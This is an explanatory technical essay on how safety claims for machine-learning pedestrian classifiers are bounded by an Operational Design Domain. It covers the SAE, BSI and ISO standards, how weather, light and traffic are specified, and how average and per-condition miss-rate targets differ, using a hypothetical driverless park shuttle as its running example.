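# Safety claims for machine-learning classifiers within an Operational Design Domain, and the problem of unanticipated conditions

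## Classifiers, safety claims and operating conditions

A classifier is a program that sorts its inputs into a fixed set of categories. For example, it might label each patch of a camera image as showing a pedestrian or not. In a machine-learning classifier, a training procedure derives the sorting rule from a large collection of examples, instead of a person writing it by hand. Driver-assistance systems and driverless vehicles rely on such classifiers to find people in the road. Because a mistake can kill someone, a developer who wants to deploy one has to claim that it is safe enough and support the claim with evidence.

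No safety claim for a classifier holds under all conditions. A pedestrian classifier that works well on a dry afternoon may work badly in sleet at dusk, so its developer will normally vouch for it only under a stated set of operating conditions, which engineers in automated driving call the Operational Design Domain (ODD). But a written list can include only the conditions that somebody anticipated, and real roads also produce others, which the safety literature calls "unknown unknowns".

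### Learning from labelled examples

The usual way to build a classifier is supervised learning, which starts from inputs that people have already labelled. Each training example is a pair: an image $x_i$ and a label $y_i$, say 1 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "no pedestrian". The classifier is a formula $f_\theta$ with a great many adjustable numbers, the parameters $\theta$, and it turns an image into a score between 0 and 1. Training is a search for parameters that make the average error over the $n$ examples small:

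$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the label. When the search ends, the developer typically freezes the parameters and measures the error rate on images not used in training.

Everything in that expression, including the labels, comes from the data. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a University of York method for arguing that a learned component is safe. It cites a medical study in which three retinal specialists provided the labels. The same model made 30% fewer errors when the specialists settled their disagreements by adjudication instead of majority vote. The expression is also an average, so a condition that appears in five out of a hundred thousand training images barely affects it. The parameters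 can therefore be badly wrong for that condition while the average looks excellent.

### Misses and false alarms

The developer turns a score into a decision by setting a threshold and treating everything above it as a pedestrian. Lowering the threshold reduces missed pedestrians but increases false alarms. The two errors do different harm, so a single accuracy figure is a poor measure of safety. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, misreading a 40 mph speed sign as 30 matters much less than misreading it as 70, though each counts as one mistake.

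Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, worked through this trade-off for an emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. They rated a missed pedestrian as very severe, with a high risk of death, but highly controllable, because the human driver can still brake. They rated braking when no pedestrian is present as somewhat less severe, though it can still be fatal, and almost uncontrollable, because the driver has no chance to counteract it. They therefore allowed the classifier to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, but limited false positives per image to 0.1% within 80 metres.

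Those ratings depend on there being a driver. On a driverless shuttle moving at walking pace, nobody on board can compensate for a missed pedestrian, while an unnecessary stop causes a jolt and some delay, or at worst a passenger's fall, so the miss becomes the more worrying error. A miss can happen even when the system detects something. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, a vehicle controlled by a developmental automated driving system struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle. Ryan and McDermid (2024) recount in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that the system kept changing its classification and losing the trajectory information, and that it gave the distracted safety driver no warning.

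### Claims that hold under conditions

A safety claim is a true-or-false statement that a system or component is acceptably safe, or meets a safety requirement, under stated conditions. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Even a small learned component can require a long safety case. Borg and colleagues chose a minimal ODD and still had to assemble the 34 items of documentation and evidence that the York method prescribes.

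Safety claims referred to an environment long before machine learning. Suppose a manufacturer rates the circuit board in a brake controller for temperatures from −40 °C to 85 °C (the figures are only for illustration). "This board works" then means "this board works between those temperatures". If the board fails at 110 °C, the claim is still true, because it doesn't cover that temperature. Such a limit is easy to work with because temperature is a single number, engineers understand physically why heat damages the board, and a cheap sensor can show when the limit has been passed. Ryan and McDermid make much the same point about physical components in general, and add that a human operator can step in when the system leaves its intended environment, because the operator understands that environment in broadly the same way as the designers did.

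A learned classifier offers little of that comfort. Its environment has many dimensions, and some of them, such as clutter, clothing and the way light falls on a wet path, have no obvious way to be measured. More fundamentally, its behaviour comes from data rather than a written specification. For conventional software, an engineer can write down what the program should do, and a reviewer can check the code against that text. But machine learning is used to detect pedestrians because nobody can write a complete description of how they appear in camera images.

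The developers still need requirements they can test, so they translate the broad ones into measurable ones. In an example from guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, a vehicle 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians on or near it. For the model, this becomes a limit on how far the box drawn around a person may exceed the person's true outline, and then a requirement to identify anyone present with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Each step makes the requirement easier to measure but can lose some of what the engineers meant. The training data then determine whatever the written requirements leave out. The same guidance describes a model for detecting acute kidney failure that was intended for both men and women, although 93.6% of its training records came from male patients. Nothing in the model's code would have shown a reviewer this mismatch. Hawkins and colleagues grant that leaving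 requirements implicit in the data is part of the appeal of machine learning, but they regard it as a serious problem for rare events, which include safety incidents.

### The Operational Design Domain and its standards

The term ODD comes from J3016, a standard published by the engineering society SAE International. The standard sorts driving automation into six levels. Level 0 has no automation. At Levels 1 and 2, a human does part of the driving and supervises the rest. From Level 3, the system performs the whole driving task while it is engaged. A Level 3 system may prompt a human to take over when it fails or leaves its domain, a Level 4 system must be able to bring the vehicle to a safe stop without help, and a Level 5 system has an unlimited domain. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task, within an ODD or without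 limits, so the term applies only to Levels 3 to 5.

SAE defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system is "specifically designed to function". The definition gives as examples restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. Heyn et al. (2022), in *Setting AI in context*, object that this leaves much room for interpretation about what belongs in an ODD and how to argue that one is complete. "Designed to function" also describes an intention rather than actual performance. If engineers design a shuttle for heavy rain but it misses people in heavy rain, those conditions are still inside the ODD, and the claim that the shuttle is safe within its ODD is false.

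The first edition of J3016 appeared in 2014, and the 2021 edition was still the latest when *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (2023) went to press. ISO and SAE also issued the 2021 text jointly as *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which ISO now lists as due for revision. J3016 named the concept but gave no detailed scheme for describing an ODD. The British Standards Institution (BSI) supplied one in August 2020 with PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020). BSI can produce a PAS, or Publicly Available Specification, quickly to meet an immediate need, but a PAS does not have the standing of a full British Standard. The UK government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles sponsored PAS 1883, and Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick was its technical author.

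PAS 1883:2020 is a hierarchical taxonomy of attributes, such as rainfall or road type, grouped under scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. It covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems. BSI presented the definition of an ODD as one step towards a safety case. It left test procedures for the attributes, and requirements for monitoring them on the road, out of scope.

The taxonomy then contributed to an international standard, ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, published in August 2023. The standard keeps the three headings almost unchanged and adds rules for writing the definition. It also separates the ODD from the "target operational domain", the real-world conditions that the vehicle may meet where it is deployed. ISO acknowledges that no ODD written in practice will capture everything that can occur in the target domain.

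Once ISO 34503 was in place, BSI turned its own document, PAS 1883, into a companion guide. The new edition, *Operational design domain* (PAS 1883:2025), appeared on 13 March 2025, and BSI withdrew the 2020 edition on 25 March. According to BSI (2025), the guide supports the implementation of ISO 34503 with further explanation and examples, and omits content that the standard has superseded. This section uses the withdrawn 2020 edition for its taxonomy and a worked example in its annex.

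### The running example: a shuttle in a park

The worked example is the ODD of a real trial. Capri, a consortium led by the engineering firm AECOM, ran small driverless pods in Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. In the first public trial, in September 2019, two pods carried visitors between stops on a circular route (Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, 2019). AECOM announced in *Driverless pods return to Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park* (2020) that the final trial, in March 2020, would carry passengers through pedestrian areas with no safety steward on board and engineers monitoring remotely. The ODD in the annex allows the pods to operate on paths shared with pedestrians, by day and by night, in rain of up to 10 mm per hour, and in light or moderate snow.

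The shuttle in the running example borrows this setting and is driverless, so it counts as Level 4. An important difference from the Capri pods is how it decides when to stop. According to the Newham Recorder's *Driverless car pilot scheme comes to Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park*, the pods had a speed limit of 5 km/h during the first trial and braked to a stop for anything that entered a zone around the front and sides, whether a person, an animal or a tree. This rule does not require the vehicle to identify pedestrians, but it causes many stops. The imaginary shuttle uses a camera and a classifier to tell pedestrians from overhanging branches and blown litter. It can therefore run more smoothly, but it can also detect a person and misclassify them as something harmless, an error that the stop-for-everything rule avoids.

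Its safety claim is that, within the ODD, the classifier misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000 encounters. An encounter is one occasion on which the classifier must recognise a pedestrian, from the moment the person comes into range until it is too late to stop. In symbols:

$$P(\text{miss in an encounter} \mid \text{conditions within the ODD}) \le 10^{-4}$$

It matters whether errors are counted per frame or per encounter, because a camera takes many frames of the same person. Suppose a classifier misses 7% of frames, the ceiling in the simulated braking system, and an encounter lasts five frames and counts as a miss only if all five fail. If the failures were independent, the classifier would miss about 1.7 encounters in a million, well within the target. If the frames always failed together, because the person wore a dark coat against a dark hedge in all five, it would miss 7% of encounters,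 700 times the target. Real classifiers fall somewhere between these two cases, and a per-frame error rate does not show where.

The figure of one in 10,000 is illustrative. No standard prescribes it, and a real developer would derive it from an analysis of the whole vehicle, covering how often a miss leads to a collision, what other sensors might catch, and how badly a slow shuttle can hurt someone. The form of the requirement is realistic, though. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) derives a similar one for a classifier that detects a particular type of sign while an aircraft taxis, with an average probability of non-detection below 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation. A shuttle that encountered 500 pedestrians a day and only just met its target would miss one about every twenty days. Most of those misses would probably injure nobody, since people step aside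 and the shuttle is slow, but the claim covers only the classifier and does not take these factors into account.

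## How weather, light and traffic are specified

The shuttle's claim holds "within the ODD", so its meaning depends on a written list of conditions. PAS 1883:2020 offers a vocabulary for writing that list. A developer works through its tree of attributes, whose main branches are scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, and states what the vehicle can handle. The PAS treats all attributes as equally important, but it defines some much more exactly than others. For example, it gives a unit and five suggested bands for rain, but no unit or bands for crowd density.

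### Scenery

Scenery covers whatever does not move. It includes zones, such as school zones or areas where tall buildings block the positioning signal; the drivable area; junctions; special structures such as tunnels and pedestrian crossings; fixed structures such as street lights and vegetation; and temporary ones such as road works. The drivable area has the longest entry, which covers the type of road, from motorways to spaces shared with pedestrians, and the road's geometry, lanes, signs, edges and surface.

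This branch covers weather through its effects on the road surface. A surface may be icy, flooded, wet, covered by snow or standing water, or contaminated with leaves, oil or mud. It may also produce a mirage, which BSI includes because reflections from the road can affect the sensors. None of these conditions has a scale. Flooding differs from standing water in cause rather than depth. A road floods when more water arrives than the drains can remove, while standing water collects in a dip.

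### Rain, wind, snow and fog

Developers must give rainfall in millimetres per hour (mm/h), the depth of water that would collect on flat ground in an hour if the rain continued at the same rate. BSI also requires them to state the interval and the area to which the figure applies. They might use the average at a rain gauge over one minute, or the average over one pixel of a weather radar map. The PAS suggests these bands, which developers may replace with their own:

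| Band | Rainfall intensity |
|---|---|
| Light rain | below 2.5 mm/h |
| Moderate rain | 2.5 to 7.6 mm/h |
| Heavy rain | 7.6 to 50 mm/h |
| Violent rain | 50 to 100 mm/h |
| Cloudburst | above 100 mm/h |

An exact rainfall rate in mm/h doesn't determine how rain will look to a camera, because the same amount of water can fall as many small drops or fewer large ones. Developers may therefore also specify the type of rain, such as a convective shower, which can start suddenly and become very intense.

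A wind specification needs two speeds in metres per second. These are an average, preferably over two to ten minutes, and a gust value, which is the highest three-second rolling average. The PAS also reproduces the Beaufort scale, but those speeds assume an instrument ten metres above open, flat ground, well above the roof of a shuttle.

The PAS gives no rate for snowfall because BSI considers a meaningful one hard to define. Instead, a human observer judges visibility. Snow is light if visibility is more than 1 km, moderate between 0.5 and 1 km, and heavy below 0.5 km. The scale applies only where snow alone limits visibility, so it can't be used for snow falling through fog. It is also only loosely related to the shuttle's problem, since the shuttle has to recognise people perhaps 20 metres away. The PAS acknowledges that the effect of snow may depend more directly on how fast it builds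 up on surfaces, which would include a camera lens.

Fog belongs to a separate group, the particulates, together with smoke, dust, volcanic ash and, near the coast, marine particles. The PAS measures obscuration by the meteorological optical range, the distance over which the air reduces a beam from a specified lamp to 5% of its original strength. If the fog is uniform and its range is $V$, the fraction of the beam left after a distance $d$ is

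$$0.05^{\,d/V}$$

In fog with a meteorological optical range of 100 metres, about 55% of a light beam remains after 20 metres, compared with about 30% when the range is 50 metres. The measure relates to human vision, so it suits ordinary cameras better than sensors that work at other wavelengths.

Temperature, hail, freezing rain and even solar flares appear only in a note, as attributes that a developer may take into account.

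### Light and the time of day

BSI classifies light conditions in lux (lx), the unit for the amount of light falling on a surface. Above 2000 lx it is day, below 1 lx it is night, and anything in between is low ambient light. This middle band includes dusk and the darkest overcast afternoons. It also includes a lit path at eleven in the evening if the measurement includes the street lamps, which typically provide between a few lux and a few tens of lux.

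For daytime, developers also specify the sun's elevation in degrees and whether it is in front of the vehicle, behind it or to one side. A low sun straight ahead can dazzle the camera, while a low sun behind lights up the people in front of the vehicle. Developers specify cloud cover in oktas, or eighths of the sky, and treat artificial light, including oncoming headlights, as a separate attribute.

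SAE's definition of the ODD mentions time-of-day restrictions, but the taxonomy has no attribute for the hour. It represents time of day mainly through illumination and sun position. This makes sense for cameras, because the light at five o'clock is very different in June and December. But some conditions depend on the hour rather than the light, such as children walking home from school or a crowd leaving a stadium. To restrict operation in those conditions, a developer has to use the zone or traffic attributes.

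### Traffic

Traffic comes under dynamic elements, a branch that covers things that move but also parked vehicles. BSI lists the density and type of agents (any road users, including animals), the volume of traffic, the flow rate and the presence of special vehicles such as ambulances. The branch also includes the automated vehicle's own speed. BSI gives no numerical bands or units for any of the traffic measures.

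Density, volume and flow rate measure different things. Engineers usually define density as the number of agents in a given space, volume as the number that pass a point during some period, and flow rate as the number that pass per unit of time. Flow is density multiplied by speed, so very different crowds can have the same flow. Half a person per square metre walking at 1.2 metres per second and two people per square metre shuffling at 0.3 metres per second both give 0.6 people per second for each metre of path width. In the slow crowd people hide one another from the camera, so a pedestrian classifier would probably miss more of them. An ODD that limited only the flow rate would not distinguish the two crowds.

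The French government's transport directorate, DGITM (2022), compared national and international approaches to defining an ODD. It found that they all describe the fixed surroundings, typically the geometry of the road, but differ on whether to include visibility and traffic density. These are two of the conditions most likely to matter for a pedestrian classifier.

### Limits that depend on one another

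Sometimes a vehicle can handle one condition only in the absence of another. In an example from BSI, a vehicle may drive at up to 70 mph without rain but only up to 40 mph in rain. A checklist with one row per attribute cannot express this. If the rain row reads "yes", a speed row of "up to 70 mph" permits that speed in the rain, while "up to 40 mph" forbids 70 mph on a dry road.

The trouble is that each row restricts one attribute without regard to the others, so a checklist permits every combination of permitted values. If $S_1, \dots, S_n$ are the sets of permitted values, the checklist describes the product $S_1 \times \dots \times S_n$. With speed $v$ in mph and rainfall $r$ in mm/h, the domain in the example is instead

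$$\{(v, r) : v \le 70 \ \text{ and } \ (r > 0 \Rightarrow v \le 40)\}$$

which is a rectangle with one corner missing. A sentence can describe that shape easily: "in rain, we do not allow speeds above 40 mph".

The annex to the PAS shows the difference by defining one ODD twice. The checklist has "Yes" for motorways. The textual version also allows motorways, but a final exception excludes them in rainfall. Someone who had only the checklist would think that driving on a motorway in rainfall was allowed. A developer could add a column of exceptions to the checklist, but it would contain the text that the checklist was meant to replace, so the limitation is a practical one.

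A textual definition can still be imprecise. In the same example, the text allows curves with a "radius of curvature" below 1/500 m, which literally means a radius of less than two millimetres. The drafters presumably meant curvature, the inverse of the radius, which would allow bends with a radius of at least 500 metres. A program that checks test results against the definition cannot correct this error as a human reader can.

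Dependencies matter for classifiers as well as speed limits. BSI advises developers to consider combinations of weather attributes, such as a high rainfall rate with a strong breeze. The shuttle's camera might work in heavy rain by day and on a dry path at night, but fail when lamps reflect off a wet path at night. Its developer could then permit rainfall of up to 10 mm/h in daylight and, say, 4 mm/h at night, which again requires a conditional statement.

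### The shuttle's domain

The annex also describes the Capri trial twice. The checklist covers the ground on which the pods may run, while the text repeats much of this and adds weather, light and other road users. Together they give the shuttle in the running example this domain:

| Attribute | What the domain includes |
|---|---|
| Type of area | Shared space only; no public roads or parking areas |
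| Geometry | Straight and curved paths, level or sloping |
| Surface material | Segmented (such as slabs or cobblestones) or uniform (such as asphalt); nothing loose |
| Surface damage | Cracks and swells; no potholes or ruts |
| Surface condition | Wet, mirage, small depths of snow or standing water; no ice or flooding |
| Wind | Up to 15 m/s |
| Rain | Up to 10 mm/h |
| Snowfall | Light and moderate |
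| Light | Day, night, cloud, artificial light |
| Other agents | Vulnerable road users, animals, non-motorised agents |

The checklist accepts only small depths of snow and standing water, and it rules out ice and flooding. The text accepts snow and standing water without a depth limit and doesn't rule out ice or flooding. Neither version gives a figure for a small depth.

The numbers are unclear in practice. The rain limit of 10 mm/h is near the bottom of the heavy band, so a developer who wrote "heavy rain" instead would have claimed to cover rain up to five times as intense. A wind of 15 m/s is a near gale on the Beaufort scale, but the text does not specify whether the limit applies to the average or to gusts. It allows "day" and "night" and leaves the reader to assume that dusk is included, presumably because the taxonomy groups night with low ambient light.

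There is no entry for the density of people, although the setting is a park that draws crowds. The term "vulnerable road users" is also broad. BSI's examples include pedestrians, cyclists, horse riders, motorcyclists and people using mobility scooters. The shuttle's developer would have to decide whether someone on a mobility scooter counts as a pedestrian before measuring how often the classifier misses pedestrians.

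### A short cloudburst and a distant gauge

Suppose that rain falls on the park at 120 mm/h for three minutes and that the rest of the hour is dry. A burst of intensity $R$ that lasts for a time $d$ has an average over a longer interval $T$ of

$$\bar{r} = \frac{R\,d}{T}$$

The average rainfall rate is 6 mm/h over the whole hour, which is within the limit, but 36 mm/h over the ten minutes that contain the burst and 120 mm/h over one minute in the middle. The Capri text states no interval, even though the PAS requires one, so readers cannot tell from it whether the shuttle was inside its domain.

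The averaging interval changes what the developer has claimed. With 500 encounters spread over a ten-hour day, the shuttle would meet two or three people during the three-minute burst, in rain twelve times as heavy as the limit. If the limit refers to an hourly average, those encounters fall within the claim, and any misses count against the target of one in 10,000. If it refers to a one-minute average, they fall outside the claim, and the operator needs some other way to keep people safe during the burst. The one-minute average follows the camera's conditions more closely, but on a showery day the shuttle would repeatedly leave and re-enter its domain. ISO allows developers to include a duration in the limit, for example by accepting up to two minutes of heavy rain.

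Variation from place to place causes a similar difficulty. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) treats the value of an attribute as a function of time and position. Rainfall is therefore written as $r(t, x, y)$, and a park has no single rainfall value at a given moment.

 

The gauge by the park entrance could show 8 mm/h while 14 mm/h falls on the shuttle 400 metres away. BSI warns that rain varies over distances as short as tens of metres, so the vehicle may meet much heavier rain than the reported figure. If the limit refers to the gauge, anyone can check whether the shuttle is in its domain, but the classifier must meet its target in whatever rain falls elsewhere while the gauge shows 10 mm/h or less. If the limit refers to the rain at the vehicle, the classifier's task is easier, but the gauge cannot show whether the claim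 applies. A developer could set the gauge limit well below the rain that the classifier can handle, but would need local weather records to choose the margin.

### Fog, and other conditions that the definition omits

The Capri text neither permits nor forbids fog. Clause 4 of the PAS has one rule about omissions, which is that a developer who names a higher-level attribute must comply with everything beneath it, even where the definition doesn't mention it. By permitting vulnerable road users, the developer has therefore also accepted horse riders.

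That rule applies to attributes below a listed one in the taxonomy, but not to those beside it. Fog comes under particulates, which the Capri text omits from its list of wind, rain, snowfall and illumination. The only category above fog that appears in the text is the heading "Environmental". If that heading permits everything under it, the shuttle's domain includes fog of any thickness, as well as volcanic ash. If it is only a heading, the definition does not settle whether fog is included, and BSI provides no default.

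ISO 34503 keeps the rule about higher levels and states that if a system can handle only light rain, its developer should write "light rain" and not "rain". Under the standard, a developer who names a zone also includes everything inside it, apart from explicit exclusions. A developer who defined the shuttle's domain as "Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park" would therefore struggle to argue that fog in the park was outside it. Developers may also leave out attributes that are irrelevant to the operating conditions, subject to the standard's rules on format. An omission may therefore mean that the developer included the condition under a broader term, thought it irrelevant, or did not think of it.

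A default for unspecified conditions removes some of this doubt. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes two modes in OpenODD, a format for writing ODDs. Restrictive mode excludes from the domain anything the definition does not specify, and permissive mode includes it. Developers can choose a mode for the whole definition or for single attributes. Under a restrictive reading of the Capri text, fog is outside the domain and the shuttle should not carry passengers in it. Under a permissive reading, the developer's claim of at most one miss in 10,000 encounters applies in every kind of fog.

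The OpenODD concept paper comes from ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes that standardises development tools. It recommends the restrictive mode for the definition as a whole, quoting an earlier British project, MUSICC, which pointed out that the real world contains conditions that no taxonomy covers. A permissive definition leaves the status of these conditions unclear, whereas a restrictive one puts them outside the domain. Excluding them fits SAE's wording, since engineers are unlikely to have designed a system specifically for something they did not foresee.

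This argument is strong for fog, which has its own entry in the taxonomy and which an instrument can detect, but weaker for conditions that have no entry. Every real scene contains details that no taxonomy lists, from the pattern on an umbrella to a new kind of pushchair, so a restrictive definition, taken literally, would leave the shuttle outside its domain all the time. Somebody still has to judge which unlisted details matter. ASAM therefore asks for completeness only relative to a chosen taxonomy. The definition must place every listed attribute inside or outside the domain, but the list can never be exhaustive.

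Software can at least prevent developers from omitting a listed attribute. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) turns part of the ISO taxonomy into a template in Pkl, Apple's language for configuration files. Some fields have default values. Developers must fill in the others, such as the side of the road on which traffic drives. A compulsory field for fog would have forced the Capri team to make a decision about it. A default value would have let the team overlook the question again, so choosing which fields have no default is a safety decision.

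### From a vocabulary to a format

BSI's PAS 1883:2020 does not cover test procedures, monitoring requirements or the format of the Operational Design Domain definition. It still requires developers to demonstrate test procedures and the driving system to monitor the domain's attributes, but does not explain how to do either.

ISO 34503 filled only the gap in format. It requires a human-readable definition with objective boundaries and with statements that include, exclude or set conditions. Developers must also record dependencies between attributes in a prescribed format, which was optional under the PAS. The standard repeats the speed example, now with 70 and 40 km/h. It requires an objective measurement for every attribute, a rule that "small depths only" would not meet. Ambient air temperature, which the PAS mentioned only in a note, has its own heading.

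According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), the ISO 34503 format gives manufacturers a standard way to state capabilities and safety restrictions. But Skoglund and colleagues object that it relies on natural language and offers no standard means of exchanging definitions between tools. This makes it hard to check automatically whether a test scenario lies inside the domain. ASAM (2025) addressed this with OpenODD 1.0.0, released on 3 April 2025, which represents inclusion and exclusion rules in machine-readable forms, including spreadsheets, and allows translation between them.

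The 2025 edition of PAS 1883 deals with some of the difficulties in the Capri example. The scope of the consultation draft, BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, includes detailed examples of how to describe wind and rain in space and time, but still excludes test procedures and monitoring requirements. According to BSI's *PAS 1883:2025 Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), the published guide also adds attributes for types of motor vehicle and vulnerable road users, so a developer can be more specific about who is on the path.

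### Operating conditions for other AI systems

Engineers have adapted the ODD to farm machinery and to ships, where rain and light still matter. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes ODDs for AI systems in general, including models that work with text and images. It starts from the premise that nobody can assess a model's safety for every conceivable use.

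Aviation authorities certify a particular design against particular requirements and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf therefore asks for a separate risk assessment for each intended application.

In place of scenery, weather and traffic, the proposed taxonomy has five categories:

- the application or domain, such as law, health or journalism
- the users and other people involved, including those whom the data describe and those who supervise the system
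- the "vector", meaning the part of the system through which harm may arise, such as a sensor, the training data or the interface
- protected characteristics, such as age, disability, language and race
- the assets at stake, such as data, computing power and money

None of these has a unit or a threshold. A gauge can show that rain has passed 10 mm/h, but no instrument shows that a conversation has moved from health into law, and a user may ask about both in one sentence. Several entries also are not operating conditions. A model's parameters are part of the system, and an organisation's money is something the system might damage.

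The list is better suited to Khlaaf's purpose, searching for hazards, than to supporting a claim like the shuttle's. Khlaaf requires assessors to consider every category, even one in which they see no risk, so that they cannot omit a subject the way the Capri text omits fog. The proposal does not cover estimating how likely each harm is. A developer who wanted to claim at most one seriously wrong answer in 10,000 would need much narrower conditions, perhaps questions in English about tenancy law from trained housing advisers, and someone would still have to write down which questions count as tenancy law.

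## What a claim of safety within the domain asserts

A written ODD specifies which conditions the shuttle's safety claim covers, but not what "safe" means under them. Without that definition, "the classifier is safe in its ODD" doesn't specify which test result would make the claim false. A developer can define "safe" in at least three testable ways, and the same classifier may meet one definition and fail another badly.

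### No errors, few on average, or few in every condition

On the strictest reading, the classifier makes no hazardous error under any condition in the ODD. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes this as a contract:

$$\forall i:\ A(i) \Rightarrow G\big(i,\,M(i)\big)$$

Here $i$ is an input and $M(i)$ is the system's output. $A(i)$ means that the input satisfies the assumptions about the operating conditions, and $G$ means that the output satisfies the guarantee. The shuttle's guarantee is that the classifier recognises the person in time. This claim allows no errors, so one miss refutes it, and no number of successes can prove it. Burton accepts that developers cannot prove it for every possible input. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue that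 developers need only show that the probability of a violation is below a limit, because every practical application has some acceptable level of risk.

Usually that probability is an average. Divide the ODD into conditions $c$ that do not overlap, and let $p_c$ be the share of encounters that occur in condition $c$ and $r_c$ the miss rate there. The shares make up the operational profile, which describes how often each condition occurs in real use. The average claim for the shuttle is

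$$\sum_c p_c\, r_c \le 10^{-4}$$

Dong and colleagues use a measure of this type, the probability of misclassifying an input drawn at random according to the operational profile. They use the profile because reliability depends on how people use a system. The same classifier, without any change to it, can therefore meet the limit in a park that empties at dusk but exceed it in one that holds evening concerts.

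The every-condition claim applies the limit to each condition separately:

$$r_c \le 10^{-4} \quad \text{for every named condition } c$$

A classifier that satisfies this claim also satisfies the average claim, because an average cannot exceed the highest rate included in it, but a classifier can satisfy the average claim without satisfying this one.

### Night rain

Suppose the shuttle's classifier performs very well except at night in the rain:

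| Conditions | Share of encounters | Miss rate | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night rain | 5% | 0.0015 | 0.000075 |
| Everything else | 95% | 0.00002 | 0.000019 |
| Whole domain | 100% | | 0.000094 |

The average miss rate is just under the limit of 0.0001, so the average claim is true. The every-condition claim is false because the miss rate in night rain is 15 times the limit. Night rain makes up a twentieth of the encounters but accounts for about 80% of all misses. Someone who crosses the park only on wet nights gets no benefit from the classifier's low miss rate on dry afternoons.

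The average claim would also become false if night rain rose from 5% of encounters to 5.5%, perhaps in a wet autumn, even though the classifier had not changed. Test results also depend on the mix of conditions. A test set with half its encounters in night rain would give a miss rate of 0.00076, while one with 1% would give 0.000035. Burton therefore wants test inputs to reflect the expected distribution in the ODD, but adds that nobody can characterise that distribution perfectly for a system as complex as automated driving.

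The every-condition claim exposes the weakness in night rain only because somebody named night rain as a condition. Suppose retraining brings the miss rate there down to 0.00009. If people with umbrellas account for a tenth of those encounters and all of the misses, the miss rate for them is nine times the limit. A developer could make umbrellas in night rain a separate condition, and could keep dividing conditions in this way. The every-condition claim is the same as the average claim if one condition covers the whole ODD, and comes close to the no-error claim if every possible input is its own condition. Finer division also leaves less evidence for each condition. At 500 encounters a day, the shuttle accumulates 10,000 encounters in 20 days, but it needs 400 days to accumulate 10,000 in night rain.

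*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a stop-sign detector that must maintain its performance across four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare, three of ambient light, three of obscuration and three of damage. That makes 1,728 combinations. Testers who start from a clear scene and vary one feature at a time need only 16, but they would miss the shuttle's worst condition, darkness combined with rain. The wording of the requirement allows either approach.

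### From a collision to a miss rate

Paterson and colleagues derive a limit for the stop-sign detector from the number of missed signs per 1,000 miles that would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They combine this with the number of signs the vehicle will meet in that distance to get an acceptable probability of missing any one sign. Dong and colleagues derive component requirements using a structured search for hazards (HAZOP) and a fault tree, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

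For the shuttle, with figures chosen only for illustration, the steps could run as follows:

1. The hazard is that the shuttle fails to stop for a person in its path and injures them.
2. The developer judges that one such injury in 10,000 days of service, or about 27 years for a single shuttle, is tolerable.
3. Perception receives half of this allowance, and the brakes, steering and planning software share the rest. Missed pedestrians may therefore cause one injury in 20,000 days.
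4. With 500 encounters a day, that is one injury in 10 million encounters.
5. Most people step aside and the shuttle is slow, so the developer estimates that one miss in 1,000 leads to an injury. The classifier may then miss one person in 10,000.

If $T$ is the tolerable number of injuries per day, $s$ the share allotted to perception, $n$ the number of encounters per day and $h$ the probability that a miss causes an injury, the permitted miss rate is

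$$r_{\max} = \frac{T\,s}{n\,h} = \frac{10^{-4} \times 0.5}{500 \times 0.001} = 10^{-4}$$

The developer can count encounters but must estimate $h$ mostly by judgement, and $h$ probably varies with the conditions. On a wet night, for example, people have their hoods up and heads down, and the path is slippery. If a miss were twice as likely to injure someone in night rain as elsewhere, the classifier in the table would cause about one injury every 12,000 days, well over its allowance, even though its average miss rate still met the target. So averaging over conditions is safe only if a miss is about equally dangerous in all of them. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, ask developers to represent high-risk inputs more heavily in their data, so that the error rate will be lower where errors do more harm.

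Published requirements do not always follow from a tolerable accident rate. Borg and colleagues began with the rule that their simulated car must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. They turned this into a requirement to identify the pedestrian whenever the radar predicted a collision in less than four seconds, and checked the four-second threshold against braking distances. But they took the required accuracy of 93% from an example in the York guidance and validated it empirically in their own system. Their tests could show whether the system achieved 93%, but not how many collisions errors in the other 7% of cases would cause on a real road.

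### From encounters to frames

A classifier processes individual frames, so the developer also has to convert the miss rate per encounter into a miss rate per frame. For example, an encounter might last five frames and count as a miss only when the classifier fails on all five. The classifier could then miss almost 16% of frames and still meet the target if the failures were independent, but only 0.01% if every failure affected all five frames of an encounter.

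Real failures cluster because successive frames are so similar. At ten frames a second and 5 km/h, the shuttle moves 14 centimetres between frames. The coat, the hedge behind it and the glare from the lamp are all still there, and whatever caused the first failure is usually still there too.

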